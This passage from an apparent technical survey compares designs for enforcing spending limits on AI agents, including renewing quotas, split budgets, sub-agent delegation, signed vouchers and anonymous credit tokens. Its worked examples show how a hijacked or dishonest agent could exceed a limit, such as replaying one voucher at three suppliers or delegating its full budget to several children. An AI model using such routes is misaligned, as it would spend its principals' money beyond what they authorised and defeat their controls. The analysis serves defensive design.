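Each reservation must be labeled with its week, so that releasing it returns room only to that week. Otherwise, if a reset sets both "spent" and "reserved" to zero and the supplier then rejects Sunday's order, releasing the $2,000 reservation takes the reserved total to minus $2,000. The agent can then spend $52,000 in the new week. With 25 such orders, it could spend $100,000.

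Some costs can only be counted in the period when the work finishes. LiteLLM cannot price a batch job when the agent submits it, because the request names a file and does not contain the prompts. It releases its initial reservation, then records the cost when the batch completes. A batch that starts on 31 October and finishes on 1 November therefore uses November's budget. An agent can also submit several batches that together exceed the limit, because nothing stays reserved while they run.

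### Renewing allowances in wallets and model gateways

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, lets the owner of a smart account (one controlled by a blockchain program) authorise someone else to spend from it. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* lists payments by agents as one use and gives an example in which the spender may take 10 USDC every seven days. A contract on the blockchain enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent's software is faulty.

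The contract applies a fixed window, although Coinbase's description mentions "rolling windows". According to *Spend Permissions*, the reference for Base, the blockchain network where Coinbase first offered the feature, the contract records a period's start, its end and one accumulated amount. It does not record when each payment occurred, so it cannot subtract old payments from the total one at a time. A spender could therefore take 10 USDC just before the reset and 10 just after. The contract measures periods in seconds from the permission's start time, which avoids problems with time zones and daylight saving. Base also specifies that the permission includes its start time but not its end time, so a payment at the exact second of expiry fails.

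MetaMask also offers an allowance that grows continuously, much as a token bucket refills, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a reset. An example in its *Caveat Enforcer Client reference* starts with 1 USDC and adds 0.1 per second up to a maximum of 10. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module*, a guide for another kind of smart account, covers a recurring allowance with a period in minutes and a one-time allowance that never resets.

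LiteLLM's gateway controls what an agent spends on language models. An operator can give one access key several budgets at once, such as $10 a day and $100 a month, so that one day of heavy spending does not use up the monthly budget. The operator can also set a separate cap for a single agent session, such as $5, that does not renew. The gateway enforces the renewing budgets only if it has a database. Without one, it logs a warning at startup and serves requests past the limit.

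| Allowance | Rule | At the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase spend permission | Fixed window from the start time | The amount used returns to zero |
| MetaMask periodic transfer | Fixed window | The full allowance returns and unused quota is lost |
| Candide recurring allowance | Period of a set number of minutes | The allowance resets automatically |
| LiteLLM key with several budgets | Fixed calendar windows | Each budget resets on its own schedule |
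| LiteLLM budget for one model | Fixed window from the first successful request | No window is open until the next successful request |
| Wang's protocol | Rolling day and week, calendar month | Old payments drop out one by one, except from the monthly total |

Resets can fail. A blockchain contract can work out the current period whenever someone tries to spend, as the pseudocode above does. LiteLLM instead uses a scheduled job that checks for due resets every ten minutes by default, so an agent may wait a little for its new quota. LiteLLM's *v1.84.4* release notes describe a more serious fault. For keys created through the web interface, the job cleared a spending counter but failed to complete the reset. The recorded spending stayed frozen at the end of the period, and each run of the job opened a brief gap in enforcement. With the fix, the job writes the new spending figure and the next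 reset date when the period changes, and no longer clears the counter beforehand.

People can also renew a quota by hand. In LiteLLM's gateway, an administrator can set a team member's recorded spending to zero in the middle of a period, which gives that member a second quota. Team administrators cannot do this for themselves.

### How a short quota epoch limits the loss

A renewing quota also limits what a faulty or hijacked agent can spend before someone notices. Let Q be the quota for each epoch, and let N be the number of quota epochs begun before detection, counting from the one in which the misuse started. Then

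loss ≤ Q × N.

If the misuse lasts for time D and each epoch has length W, N is at most D/W, rounded up, plus one. The bound includes an extra epoch because misuse can start just before a reset.

Suppose an attacker takes over the ordering agent on Sunday at 23:50, when it has not yet used any of its current quotas. Someone stops the agent on Tuesday at 08:55.

| Quota | Epochs begun | Greatest loss |
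|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a week | 2 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 a day | 3 | $30,000 |
| $2,000 an hour | 34 | $68,000 |
| $10,000 a day and $2,000 an hour | 3 days, 34 hours | $22,000 |

The daily quota cuts the possible loss by more than two thirds. Replacing it with an hourly quota raises the possible loss again, because the hourly quota must allow one full order and so cannot shrink in proportion to the epoch. Shorter epochs help only while the quota shrinks with them. Using both quotas works best, because the hourly quota slows the agent until the daily quota stops it.

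Under the $10,000 bucket, the agent could place eight orders in the same 33 hours, for a loss of $16,000. The timing of the attack makes no difference because the bucket never resets.

These figures hold only if someone revokes the agent's credential as soon as the problem is detected. If someone notices the problem on Tuesday but revokes the credential on Wednesday, Wednesday's quota adds to the possible loss. If nobody notices, the loss grows with every renewal. An issuer can cap it by also giving the grant an end date or a lifetime limit. A $50,000 weekly quota that ends after 26 full weeks allows at most $1.3 million, while a lifetime limit of $400,000 would stop the agent after eight full weeks of misuse.

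## Dividing one limit among enforcers and sub-agents

With a single running total, every enforcer has to contact the state authority before every action. An issuer can avoid most of that traffic by dividing the limit into parts in advance. If the parts never add up to more than the limit and no holder exceeds its part, the total stays within the limit even if the holders never communicate.

For a limit L, suppose that holder i receives the part qᵢ and spends sᵢ. The conservation rule is:

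if 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ qᵢ for every i, and q₁ + ... + qₙ ≤ L, then s₁ + ... + sₙ ≤ L.

Each holder can check from its own records that its spending is within its part of the limit (sᵢ ≤ qᵢ). The sum of the parts can exceed the whole limit only if someone changes the parts, so the holders must coordinate when someone creates, enlarges or moves a part, but not when they spend.

Without such a division, two enforcers that lose contact might each keep counting against the full $50,000 and allow $30,000 in spending, for a total of $60,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) attributes the problem to the fact that spending in one disconnected part of a network removes an option in another. The protocol it proposes for agents starts from exclusive preallocation, which assigns each unit of the budget to one holder in advance.

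### Quota slices for five enforcers

Madhira proposes quota slices, which apply this idea to enforcers. The issuer assigns the slices in advance to single enforcers or clusters, and each holder works alone until the quota epoch ends.

Suppose the ordering agent buys from five suppliers, each with its own enforcer, and the issuer divides the weekly $50,000 limit equally. Each enforcer gets $10,000, enough for five orders of $2,000. Each enforcer still has to reserve money from its share in one indivisible step, because the agent can send it several requests at once.

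Equal slices keep total spending within the limit, but one enforcer can run out while others have money left. If the factory needs $18,000 of goods from one supplier and $8,000 from another, the first enforcer stops after $10,000 and refuses four orders, while $32,000 of the weekly limit goes unused.

Small slices also leave remainders. With eight enforcers, each slice is $6,250, which covers three orders and leaves $250. The eight remainders add up to $2,000, which would cover another order, but no single enforcer has enough left to allow it. With 30 enforcers, each slice is about $1,667, and the agent can't place a single full-sized order. Khan's three-agent test failed in the same way when an equal split gave each agent less than the estimated cost of one call.

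The issuer can base the next epoch's slices on recent demand, much as operators of web services shift a traffic limit to their busier servers. This reduces the waste as long as demand is steady. Each enforcer also needs a minimum slice, here $2,000, because an enforcer that starts with nothing can never show any demand.

Alternatively, the issuer can oversubscribe the quota by assigning slices that add up to more than the limit, in the expectation that the enforcers won't all be busy at once. The worst overshoot is then

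(q₁ + ... + qₙ) − L.

Suppose five enforcers share a weekly limit of $50,000. Each receives $4,000 of legitimate orders in a quiet week and $14,000 in a busy one, and each has a one-in-four chance of being busy, independently of the others. If each may approve up to $14,000 a week, total spending could reach $70,000, which is $20,000 over the limit. But it passes $50,000 only when at least four enforcers are busy in the same week, which happens one week in 64 on average. If each may approve only $10,000, at least one enforcer would have to refuse legitimate orders in 76% of weeks.

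The one-in-64 figure depends on the enforcers being busy at different times. A seasonal rush can make them all busy at once, and a hijacked agent would visit all five deliberately. In those cases the issuer can rely only on the $20,000 bound.

Madhira concedes that epoch-based quotas carry a temporary risk of over-allocation when several enforcers hold slices at once. He calls the risk bounded and governable but gives no formula for it. Over-allocation happens only if the slices add up to more than the quota, or if the issuer reassigns a slice while its old holder is still using it.

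When enforcers don't share a record, Schrock lets the issuer promise only a separate limit for each one, because two enforcers with separate records might each approve spending the full budget. Five separate limits of $10,000 still cap the total at $50,000, as long as the issuer hasn't assigned the same money twice.

A slice lets an enforcer count its spending without a lookup, but Madhira's enforcer still needs a network connection to check for revocation at every request.

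### Escrow, demarcation and bounded counters

Database researchers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed, because many customers can draw on the same stock or account at once. O'Neil's *Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) deals with figures that nearly every transaction adds to or subtracts from, such as the quantity on hand or the total cash received. It discusses an earlier method, Fast Path, whose theory dates from 1974 and 1975.

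If each transaction locks such a figure until it finishes, all the others must wait. Under the escrow method, a transaction instead sets aside the quantity it needs and lets the others continue. The database allows a withdrawal only if the limit would hold no matter which pending transactions succeed or fail. If $6,000 remains under the limit, it can accept three pending orders of $2,000 at the same time. It refuses a fourth, even though one of the three may still fail, and it does not count a pending refund until the refund is final. The reservations in the section on concurrent requests use the same idea, with a single record that all enforcers share.

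The demarcation protocol splits a shared limit into a separate limit for each site. Barbara-Milla's *The Demarcation Protocol* gives the example of two air bases with 80 aircraft each that must keep at least 100 between them. If each base must keep 50, it can dispose of 30 without asking the other. Without separate limits, each disposal would require a transaction across both sites, which fails when either site or the network is down.

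The two minimums can change, but the order of the changes matters. Suppose the first base wants to dispose of 40 aircraft. The second base must raise its minimum from 50 to 60 before the first lowers its minimum to 40. If the message between them gets lost, the minimums add up to 110, which is stricter than necessary but safe. If the first base lowered its minimum first, the minimums would add up to only 90 until the second base raised its own, and the bases could together fall below 100.

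Bounded counters extend the method to any number of replicas, which are copies of the same data on different machines. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (2018)*, an overview of data structures whose copies can change separately and still merge correctly, describes how each replica receives a share of the allowed decrements, the total of which never exceeds the counter's value. A replica can accept decrements without contacting the others until it has used up its share.

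*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) gives the details for a counter that must not fall below a minimum K. With K = 10 and a starting value of 40, the replicas hold 30 decrement rights between them. A table R records who holds these rights. R[i][i] is the amount that replica i created, and R[i][j] is the amount it has passed to replica j. If U[i] is the amount that replica i has used, it may still spend

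R[i][i] + (amounts received from others) − (amounts passed to others) − U[i].

For a spending limit, the counter holds the money left, and its minimum is zero. Suppose enforcers A and B each start with $10,000. A spends $2,000 and transfers $4,000 to B, which leaves A with $4,000. B has spent nothing, so it can spend $14,000 as soon as it learns of the transfer.

### Moving a slice, or losing one in a crash

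The bounded counter makes such a transfer safe against lost and repeated messages. A reduces its own rights first, by raising R[A][B] from zero to $4,000. Only A changes the entries in its own row, and they never decrease, so when two copies of the table differ, the larger entry is the newer one. If B receives the message twice, the entry is still $4,000. If the message is lost, the money remains unavailable to both enforcers until they next compare tables.

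A message containing only an instruction to add $4,000 would be unsafe, because B would add the amount again if the message arrived twice. To prevent this, B would have to remember the identifier of every transfer it had already accepted, just as a payment system stores idempotency keys to avoid repeating a payment.

A must also save each payment and transfer to permanent storage before acting on it. Otherwise, if A crashed and restarted from an older copy of its records, it would treat money it had already spent or given away as still available.

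Suppose an enforcer with a $10,000 slice allows $4,000 of orders and then crashes. If its records survive, it can restart and use the remaining $6,000. If they don't, the issuer cannot tell how much of the slice is left and has to treat all of it as spent until the epoch ends, which leaves $6,000 of the weekly limit unusable.

If the issuer gives a replacement enforcer a fresh $10,000, the week's total could reach $54,000, because the other four enforcers can allow $40,000 and the crashed one has already allowed $4,000. If the first enforcer had only lost its connection and kept allowing orders, the total could reach $60,000.

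An expiry time on the slice solves part of this problem. Once that time has passed, plus a margin for clock differences, the old enforcer can no longer use the slice. The expiry doesn't show how much the enforcer had already used, so the issuer can reassign only the amount that surviving records show to be unused.

Smaller portions reduce the quota lost when an enforcer crashes. If the issuer hands out portions of size p and each enforcer requests another when it runs out, a crash makes at most p unusable, but using the whole limit L takes at least L/p requests. With a weekly limit of $50,000 and orders of $2,000 each, portions of $10,000 need only five requests a week. Portions of $2,000 reduce the possible loss to one order but need 25 requests, one for every order, which is as much traffic as a central running total would create.

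### When each child gets the parent's full limit

An agent that delegates work divides its authority in a similar way, but a common delegation rule does not enforce the conservation rule. In Madhira's model, a sub-agent's numeric limit cannot exceed its parent's. This works well for a per-action ceiling, because if two sub-agents may each place orders of up to $2,000, no order exceeds $2,000.

A cumulative limit, however, can be exceeded even when no child has a higher limit than its parent. If a parent with a $50,000 limit creates two children with $50,000 each, the children can spend $100,000 together. If every agent does the same, this total doubles with each level of delegation, and the eight agents in the third generation could spend $400,000.

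Equal limits do no harm if every payment also counts towards one total for the whole family, as in Wang's protocol. Madhira's model could work this way, because a delegated credential must keep every condition of its parent, including the reference to a state authority. If the state authority uses the same running total for both children's credentials, it refuses the 26th order whichever child sends it. If it starts a new total for each credential, the children can spend $100,000. Madhira requires every new type of condition to have its own delegation rule, but states none for the cumulative limit.

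When child agents have separate totals, the parent must subtract what it gives them from its own limit. Each agent's own spending plus the amounts it gives its children must not exceed the amount it received. An agent without children therefore spends at most what it received, and so do a parent and its children combined. The same holds at each level up the tree, so all the agents together stay within the original limit.

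### Whether creating a child reduces the parent's budget

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe an authorization layer that gives an agent a short-lived credential for each approved use of a tool. AgentCap is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. Its credentials also carry a budget, counted in calls. A child's credential is valid only if

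a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The marked letters describe the child and the unmarked ones describe the parent. The child has the same action a and resource r as the parent, at most as many calls b, an expiry e that is no later, and fewer levels of further delegation d.

These conditions compare the child's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation, but they don't reduce the parent's budget. One of the paper's sample rules allows a single bank transfer within 30 seconds. If a supervisor agent delegated that permission to two workers, each with a budget of one call, both credentials would satisfy b′ ≤ b and the workers could make two transfers in total.

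A gateway could prevent this by keeping a shared count for the supervisor and its workers, but the paper describes no such count. In the delegation tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These results do not show what happens when several valid children together exceed their parent's limit. The conditions guarantee that authority never grows along a single chain of delegation, but this does not limit the total across several children, because they are on separate chains.

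*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that budgets an agent's tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library deducts the child's allowance from the parent's budget, so the two cannot use the same part of the budget. Anything limited for the parent must also be limited for the child. Concordat performs these checks while the program runs, whereas Khan's Rust budget type lets the compiler reject code that reuses a budget after splitting it.

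An early version, 0.0.3, mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so a split could enlarge the parent's budget. If an agent with 50,000 tokens created a child with minus 20,000, the parent was left with 70,000. It could use all of them, and the child could not offset the extra 20,000 by spending a negative amount. The two budgets still added up to 50,000, so a check of the sum alone would not catch the error. A safe split also requires that neither budget be negative.

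Version 0.0.3 also let an agent continue after it had spent its dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4 and credits Halil Talha Ertan with reporting two budget errors. The paper's experiments test whether agents ask customers for confirmation before changing a booking, so they don't show whether the corrected budget code works.

In Schrock's draft, the issuer must reserve a child's amount from the parent's budget and then mark it as consumed before the state authority can register the child. The record of this operation names the exact child credential and its amount, permissions and period of validity. Each operation can be used for only one child.

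Suppose a parent with $50,000 tries to create three children with $20,000 each at the same time. Each request is acceptable on its own, but the state authority can approve only two, which leaves the parent with $10,000. The draft requires every implementation to pass a test of this kind with at least three simultaneous requests.

If the system crashes after charging the parent but before registering the child, the parent's money stays spent. The draft forbids a silent refund, and the unfinished delegation remains on record until someone resolves it. A retry can finish the registration under the same charge, but it cannot create a second child.

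Schrock's team has tested its reference software with many simultaneous children and with a failed registration. The team also showed that two separate stores can break the limit. However, the software does not yet link each child to its parent's signed credential in the way the draft requires.

| Design | Limit on a child | Effect on the parent's budget |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | No more calls than the parent | The paper describes no deduction |
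| Concordat | The allowance split off for it | Falls by the allowance |
| Schrock's draft | The amount the parent has paid for it | Falls before the child can act |

### Returning what a child did not spend

A child agent given $20,000 may finish its task after spending only $6,000. Neither Concordat's paper nor Schrock's draft gives a rule for returning the other $14,000 to the parent. In Schrock's draft, the parent's $20,000 counts as consumed once it funds the child, and no later step lowers that figure.

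To make a refund safe under the conservation rule, the state authority would first have to stop the child from making new reservations. It would then subtract everything the child has spent, reserved or given to its own children. Finally, it would move the remainder to the parent in one indivisible step and record the refund so that it is not repeated, which would create money.

Suppose the child has spent $6,000 of its $20,000, has a $2,000 order with an unknown outcome, and has given $5,000 to a sub-agent of its own. The state authority can safely return the remaining $7,000. If the sub-agent later closes with $3,000 unspent, the authority can return that too by the same procedure. The $2,000 stays charged while the order's outcome is unknown.

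The order of these steps matters, as it did for the air bases. If the state authority credits the parent before it stops the child, both can spend the same $7,000. The refund also has to go back to the week the money came from, as with a released reservation.

Without a refund rule, the parent can limit how much money goes unused by giving a child small amounts, one after another. In Schrock's draft, each additional amount needs a new credential because the signed budget cannot change. Giving a child $20,000 in amounts of $4,000 would take five credentials, but at most $4,000 would go unused.

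### Revoking a child in the middle of an action

Suppose someone revokes the same child just as it is sending a $2,000 order. Under Schrock's rules, the state authority processes the revocation and the start of the order one after the other. If the revocation comes first, the order cannot start, and the holder of the reservation can release the $2,000. If the order comes first, the money stays charged and the enforcer records the outcome as usual. The revocation blocks later orders but does not recall this one, and it gives the child no extra time to finish related work.

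The same sequence applies if the agent is creating a child of its own at that moment. If the revocation comes first, it blocks the transfer of money. If the transfer comes first, it stands, and what happens to the new child depends on a setting in the revoked agent's credential.

In "direct" mode, revoking an agent leaves its existing children active. In "cascade" mode, revoking an agent also stops all its descendants from making new reservations or creating children. The issuer must choose the mode when it signs the credential. Direct mode lets a sub-agent finish useful work after its parent is revoked. However, a hijacked parent could move its whole $50,000 to children before being revoked. The total would stay within the limit, but the attacker would keep control of the money.

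AgentCap checks for revocation at every link in the chain before it forwards a call, so revoking a parent disables all its descendants. Madhira also requires revocation to reach every credential derived from the revoked one.

Cascading revocation makes separate budgets less independent. Each child can still count its own usage alone, but before every action the system has to confirm that none of the child's ancestors has been revoked. In Schrock's draft, the ancestors' revocation records must be in the same store as the child's budget, because a cached copy could miss a recent revocation. A parent with many children can become a bottleneck, since every child's request needs the parent's record. Schrock therefore requires limits on the depth of delegation, on the work done to admit a request and on how long a request may wait for a lock. If the system cannot establish the state of every relevant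 ancestor, it refuses the action.

The draft also lets an operator freeze a whole group of grants if nobody knows which sub-agent is misbehaving. The freeze raises the group's policy version, and an order reserved under the old version cannot start, even after someone lifts the freeze. An automatic monitor may hold a credential that lets it trigger freezes but not lift them. That credential must have a limited budget, so the monitor can freeze a group only a set number of times.

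## Signed proofs of the amount already used

Dividing a limit among enforcers lets them work without communicating, but it can leave money at one supplier when the agent needs it at another. With a state voucher, the agent carries a record of the whole remaining limit, which each enforcer can read without a common database. Madhira proposes vouchers for settings with several organisations, where an enforcer can't rely on a constant connection to the state authority.

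The idea's weakness is that the agent holds the record of its own spending. It can't alter a signed voucher, but it can replay one by presenting an old copy that shows more money left. Madhira first claims only that vouchers make replay more difficult, but later claims that they preserve resistance to replay without a state authority that is always online. He has not implemented the design, and he lists replay resistance among the properties that need practical experience before standardization.

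### One update between two suppliers

A voucher in Madhira's proposal contains the balance, a sequence number that rises with every update, a signed timestamp, and a chain of signatures that links it to earlier updates. Suppose the weekly limit is $50,000, and on Monday the state authority signs voucher 0 for the full amount. After 19 orders of $2,000 each, the agent holds voucher 19, which supplier A signed at 10:00 with a balance of $12,000. At 10:05 the agent sends supplier B an order for $2,000 and the voucher.

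B's enforcer checks the credential and the limit per order as usual. It then applies three tests to the voucher:

1. The voucher must extend the chain that B has already accepted. If the last voucher B saw was number 12, number 19 passes. A voucher that B has already used, or one with a lower number, fails.
2. The voucher must be no older than the freshness window, which an industry profile sets. This one is five minutes old.
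3. The signature must come from an enforcer or state authority that appears in a trust registry, a list of parties vetted for this role. A is on the list.

The voucher passes and the balance covers the order, so B allows the order and signs voucher 20. The new voucher shows $10,000 left and the time 10:05, and it links back to voucher 19. The agent takes voucher 20 to its next supplier. If the agent shows voucher 19 to B again, B refuses it.

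### One voucher, three suppliers

The agent now copies voucher 20 and shows it at 10:06 to suppliers C, D and E, which cannot communicate with each other. Each supplier sees a balance of $10,000, allows five orders of $2,000, and signs its own vouchers 21 to 25, the last with a balance of zero. The agent has spent $30,000 from a balance of $10,000. Its total for the week is $70,000, which is $20,000 over the limit.

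Every test passes at every step. Voucher 20 is newer than anything C, D or E has accepted, it is one minute old, and B's signature on it is genuine. Each later voucher has the next number and a correct link to the one before. The history splits into three branches after voucher 20, and each supplier sees only its own.

Stronger signatures would not help, because D cannot distinguish an honest agent that has come straight from B from one that has just spent $10,000 at C. D receives the same data and holds the same records in both cases, so any rule that allows the honest order also allows the dishonest one.

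The chain of signatures does limit how much each supplier can approve. Suppose every enforcer accepts only vouchers whose chain includes the last voucher it signed itself. All the orders it allows then lie on one branch, and the balance along a branch only falls. If R is the balance where the branches split and m is the number of enforcers, then

total spent after the split ≤ m × R.

The agent may also start from an older voucher with a higher balance, if that voucher is still within the freshness window. R is then the higher balance.

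Checking only the sequence number would be weaker. With only C and D, the bound is $20,000. The agent spends $10,000 at C, whose last voucher is number 25. It then shows voucher 20 to D and places ten orders of $100, so D's last voucher is number 30, with $9,000 left. If C checks only the number, it accepts voucher 30 and allows another $9,000. The agent can also spend the same $9,000 at D, for a total of $29,000.

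An honest agent can also cause a split if it runs three purchasing tasks in parallel and gives each a copy of voucher 20. To stay within the limit, it has to wait for the new voucher after each order before placing the next.

The issuer would probably bear the loss. Madhira does not consider an enforcer negligent if it followed the rules and the harm came from a delay within the permitted window. He attributes such a loss to the arrangement the issuer chose. C, D and E could each show a complete and correct audit record for their $10,000.

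### A shared register of the latest voucher

The suppliers can prevent the split if they share a register that holds the latest sequence number for each grant. Before an enforcer allows an order, it asks the register to advance:

```
advance(grant, shown):
    atomically:
        if latest[grant] != shown:   return DENY
        latest[grant] = shown + 1
    return OK
```

C presents number 20 and moves the register to 21. When D and E then present number 20, the register rejects both requests. As with reservations, the register must compare the number and update its own in one indivisible step.

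If C crashes after moving the register to 21 but before handing over voucher 21, the agent is left with voucher 20, which nobody accepts any more. C can avoid this by signing voucher 21 first and storing a copy in the register in the same step that moves it to 21, so that the agent can collect the voucher later.

This remedy gives up the main advantage of vouchers, because an enforcer that can't reach the register has to refuse the order. Madhira's enforcers already need a connection for revocation checks. But many servers can hold copies of a revocation list, while the register must have one current value that the enforcers can change. An issuer who can maintain such a register could also store the running total in it.

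### Anonymous credit tokens

A register of this kind can work without revealing who is spending. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies a token that holds a hidden balance and can be used only once. When the holder spends part of the balance, the issuer returns a new token for the rest. In the paper's example, Alice buys 1,000 credits for an online service, makes a call that costs 50, and receives a new token worth 950. The service can't link her calls to each other or to her purchase.

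The protocol replaces the sequence number with a random number k, called a nullifier. Alice chooses k and sends the issuer only a commitment to it, a value that fixes k without revealing it. The issuer signs the commitment together with the credit amount c. To spend an amount s, she takes these steps:

1. She reveals k and s and proves that she holds a signed token with this k and a balance c of at least s. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the issuer that a claim is true without revealing the private values behind it, here the balance.
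2. She sends a commitment to the remaining balance c − s and to a new nullifier.
3. The issuer looks for k in its database of used nullifiers. If k is there, it refuses. Otherwise it verifies the proof, stores k and signs the new commitment.

The proof has to rule out a negative balance. The protocol does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2²⁵², so if s were larger than c, the difference would wrap round to a very large positive number. Alice therefore commits to c − s one binary digit at a time and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. The draft allows at most 128 digits, which is too few to represent a number that has wrapped round. For a balance of up to $10,000 counted in cents, 20 digits are enough, and the whole proof is about 3 kilobytes.

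If the agent in the three-supplier example had such a token instead of voucher 20, C would forward the proof to the issuer, which would store k. D and E would forward the same k, and the issuer would refuse both. Schlesinger and Katz discuss this parallel attack and require the issuer to check and store k in a single database transaction. The protection comes from the database, which grows by 32 bytes with each spent token. A million orders therefore take 32 megabytes, and the issuer can delete old entries only if tokens expire.

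In the draft's basic form, verifying a proof requires the issuer's secret key, so a supplier cannot do it alone. A working version of the draft adds a second form whose spending proofs anyone can verify. With that form, D could confirm offline that the token was genuine and held enough money, but couldn't tell whether C had already accepted it.

The design also handles costs that are known only afterwards. The agent can spend $2,000 provisionally, and if the order comes to $1,850, the issuer adds $150 to the new token. The agent has no valid token until the issuer replies. Schlesinger counts this as an advantage in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a slide presentation on the same design, because each token can serve only one request at a time. The issuer can also revoke a token by refusing to return the remaining balance. According to the slides, Cloudflare and Google are exploring the tokens as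 a way to limit AI agents' request rates.

A lost reply also causes trouble here, because if the issuer has already stored k, a retry looks like double spending under the draft's procedure. To avoid this, the issuer would have to keep each reply and return it when the identical request arrives again, as payment systems do with idempotency keys.

An agent can transfer a token safely by spending zero credits, which cancels the old nullifier and creates a new token with the same balance. A parent agent could use this to give credits to a sub-agent without keeping a usable copy. But the anonymity is a drawback for a company that must later explain which agent bought what. Madhira wants every decision to leave an audit record that names the agent, whereas these tokens prevent the issuer from linking purchases. They suit a website that limits unknown visitors better than a finance department that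 supervises its own agents. The draft's status page lists it as an individual submission, last updated in February 2026, with no formal standing as a standard.

### A voucher for one named enforcer

B could also write the name of the next supplier into voucher 20. If the voucher names C, then D and E refuse it without contacting anyone. Madhira's credentials also name their recipients and may name several, but a voucher must name exactly one, because two named enforcers could each accept it.

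Every enforcer must also record any balance it has signed over to another. After B signs a voucher for C, the agent may ask B for a second one made out to D. B must refuse, since it no longer holds the balance. C must record that it has received voucher 20, so that the agent can't use it there twice. These two rules ensure that only one enforcer at a time can approve spending from the balance, so the voucher the agent carries moves a quota slice from B to C.

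The agent has to know its next supplier in advance. If C turns out to have no stock, the agent needs a new voucher from C that passes the balance to D. If C is offline, the agent cannot spend the balance. B can reduce this risk by splitting the balance, for example into $6,000 for C and $4,000 for D. The agent could then order from both at once, but D could not approve more than $4,000, even if C had nothing to sell.

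### A counter that cannot go back

The suppliers could also accept an offline voucher if the agent were physically unable to use it twice. Software alone can't guarantee this, because whoever runs the agent can save a copy of its memory, let it spend the money and then restore the copy. A trusted monotonic counter is a small piece of protected hardware that holds a number and a signing key. It can raise the number but never lower it, even after a restart.

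In 2009, Levin, Douceur and colleagues described TrInc, a minimal design of this kind. The hardware signs statements that tie a message to a step of the counter, such as "from 20 to 21", and it never signs two statements for the same step.

For the ordering agent, the message would be the complete order, including the supplier's name. The agent asks its counter to sign the order to C, and the counter moves from 20 to 21. C checks that the signed step starts at the number on the voucher, allows the order and signs voucher 21. If the agent then shows voucher 20 to D, D requires a signed step from 20 to 21 for its own order. The hardware can no longer produce that step, so D refuses, even though it has no record of C's order. If the connection to C fails, the agent can send C the same signed order again, and C must treat both copies as one order.

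Every agent then needs such hardware, and every supplier has to trust the manufacturer's key. The issuer must bind each grant to one counter, since an agent with two counters could open two branches. An agent that moves to another computer has to stay connected to its old counter or obtain a new voucher. If the hardware breaks, the agent can't spend the remaining money until the issuer establishes how much is left. An attacker who extracts the key from the hardware defeats the protection, because he can sign the step from 20 to 21 as often as he likes.

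Keeping the agent's ordinary signing key in protected hardware isn't enough, because without a counter the hardware would still sign all three orders. Madhira suggests noting such protection in the audit record, which helps investigators find out whether someone stole the key.

### Catching the agent afterwards

If C, D and E compare their records on Friday, they find three different vouchers numbered 21, all of which extend voucher 20. If the agent also signed each order with its own key, these records prove that someone with the key used the same balance three times. A supplier could not have forged them. The issuer can then revoke the credential and collect a penalty.

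A penalty deters only a party that expects to lose by cheating. In the example, the split yields $20,000 in unauthorized purchases. If the suppliers discover four out of five such cases, the penalty must exceed $25,000, and the agent's owner must either deposit the money in advance or be someone a court can force to pay. The issuer of a spending limit also wants protection against its own agent's mistakes and against hijackers, and a hijacker loses nothing when the agent's owner pays the penalty.

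Cryptographers first worked on this kind of detection for electronic cash. A digital coin is as easy to copy as a voucher, and a shop without a connection to the bank can't know whether the customer has already spent it elsewhere. In 1988, Chaum, Fiat and Naor proposed a solution that keeps an honest customer anonymous but identifies one who spends a coin twice.

Let I be the customer's identity, written as a string of bits. The coin contains k pairs of hidden values, and each pair consists of

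a random string aᵢ, and aᵢ ⊕ I,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The customer prepares the pairs, and the bank inspects a random sample before it signs the rest unseen. When the customer pays, the shop chooses at random which half of each pair the customer must open. Either half alone looks random. A second shop makes its own choices, and unless they match the first shop's in all k pairs, the bank obtains both halves of at least one pair when the shops deposit the coin. It then computes aᵢ ⊕ (aᵢ ⊕ I) = I. With 20 pairs, a cheat escapes about once in a million attempts.

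Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues applied the idea to quotas in 2006, under the name periodic n-times anonymous authentication. A user may authenticate n times in each period without revealing who they are, and the allowance renews by itself. The user's device computes the i-th serial number of a period as

Sᵢ = F(secret, period, i), for i from 1 to n,

where F gives results that look random to anyone without the secret. The device attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the formula correctly and that i is between 1 and n. It can therefore produce only n different serial numbers, and any further use repeats one. A second value in each message lets the servers calculate the user's identity from a repetition. With n = 25, a period of a week and orders of at most $2,000, this would express the $50,000 limit. But if the agent uses the same 25 numbers at three suppliers, each accepts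 them until the suppliers compare their lists.

The Internet-Draft *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) takes a related approach for websites. It specifies a credential that a client can present a fixed number of times without letting the server link one use to another. According to the document history of the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the responsible working group stopped work on the project on 22 July 2026. It stopped because it had not found an attractive version whose unlinkability would withstand quantum computers, not because of how well the credentials enforce their limit. The group chose to concentrate on alternatives that offer such unlinkability.

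Schlesinger and Katz state that the unlinkability of their credit tokens does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power, so a quantum computer would not break it. But a quantum computer could break the assumption that protection against forged tokens relies on, and forgery matters more to an issuer enforcing a spending limit.

Rate-limiting nullifiers, a construction from the Ethereum community, make the penalty automatic. Each member of a group deposits money and holds a secret number a₀. For each period, the member's software derives another number a₁ from a₀ and the period. Every message must include one point (x, y) on the line

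y = a₀ + a₁x,

where x is a hash of the message, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the point is correct and that its sender belongs to the group. It must also include a hash of a₁, so that other members notice when two messages come from the same line.

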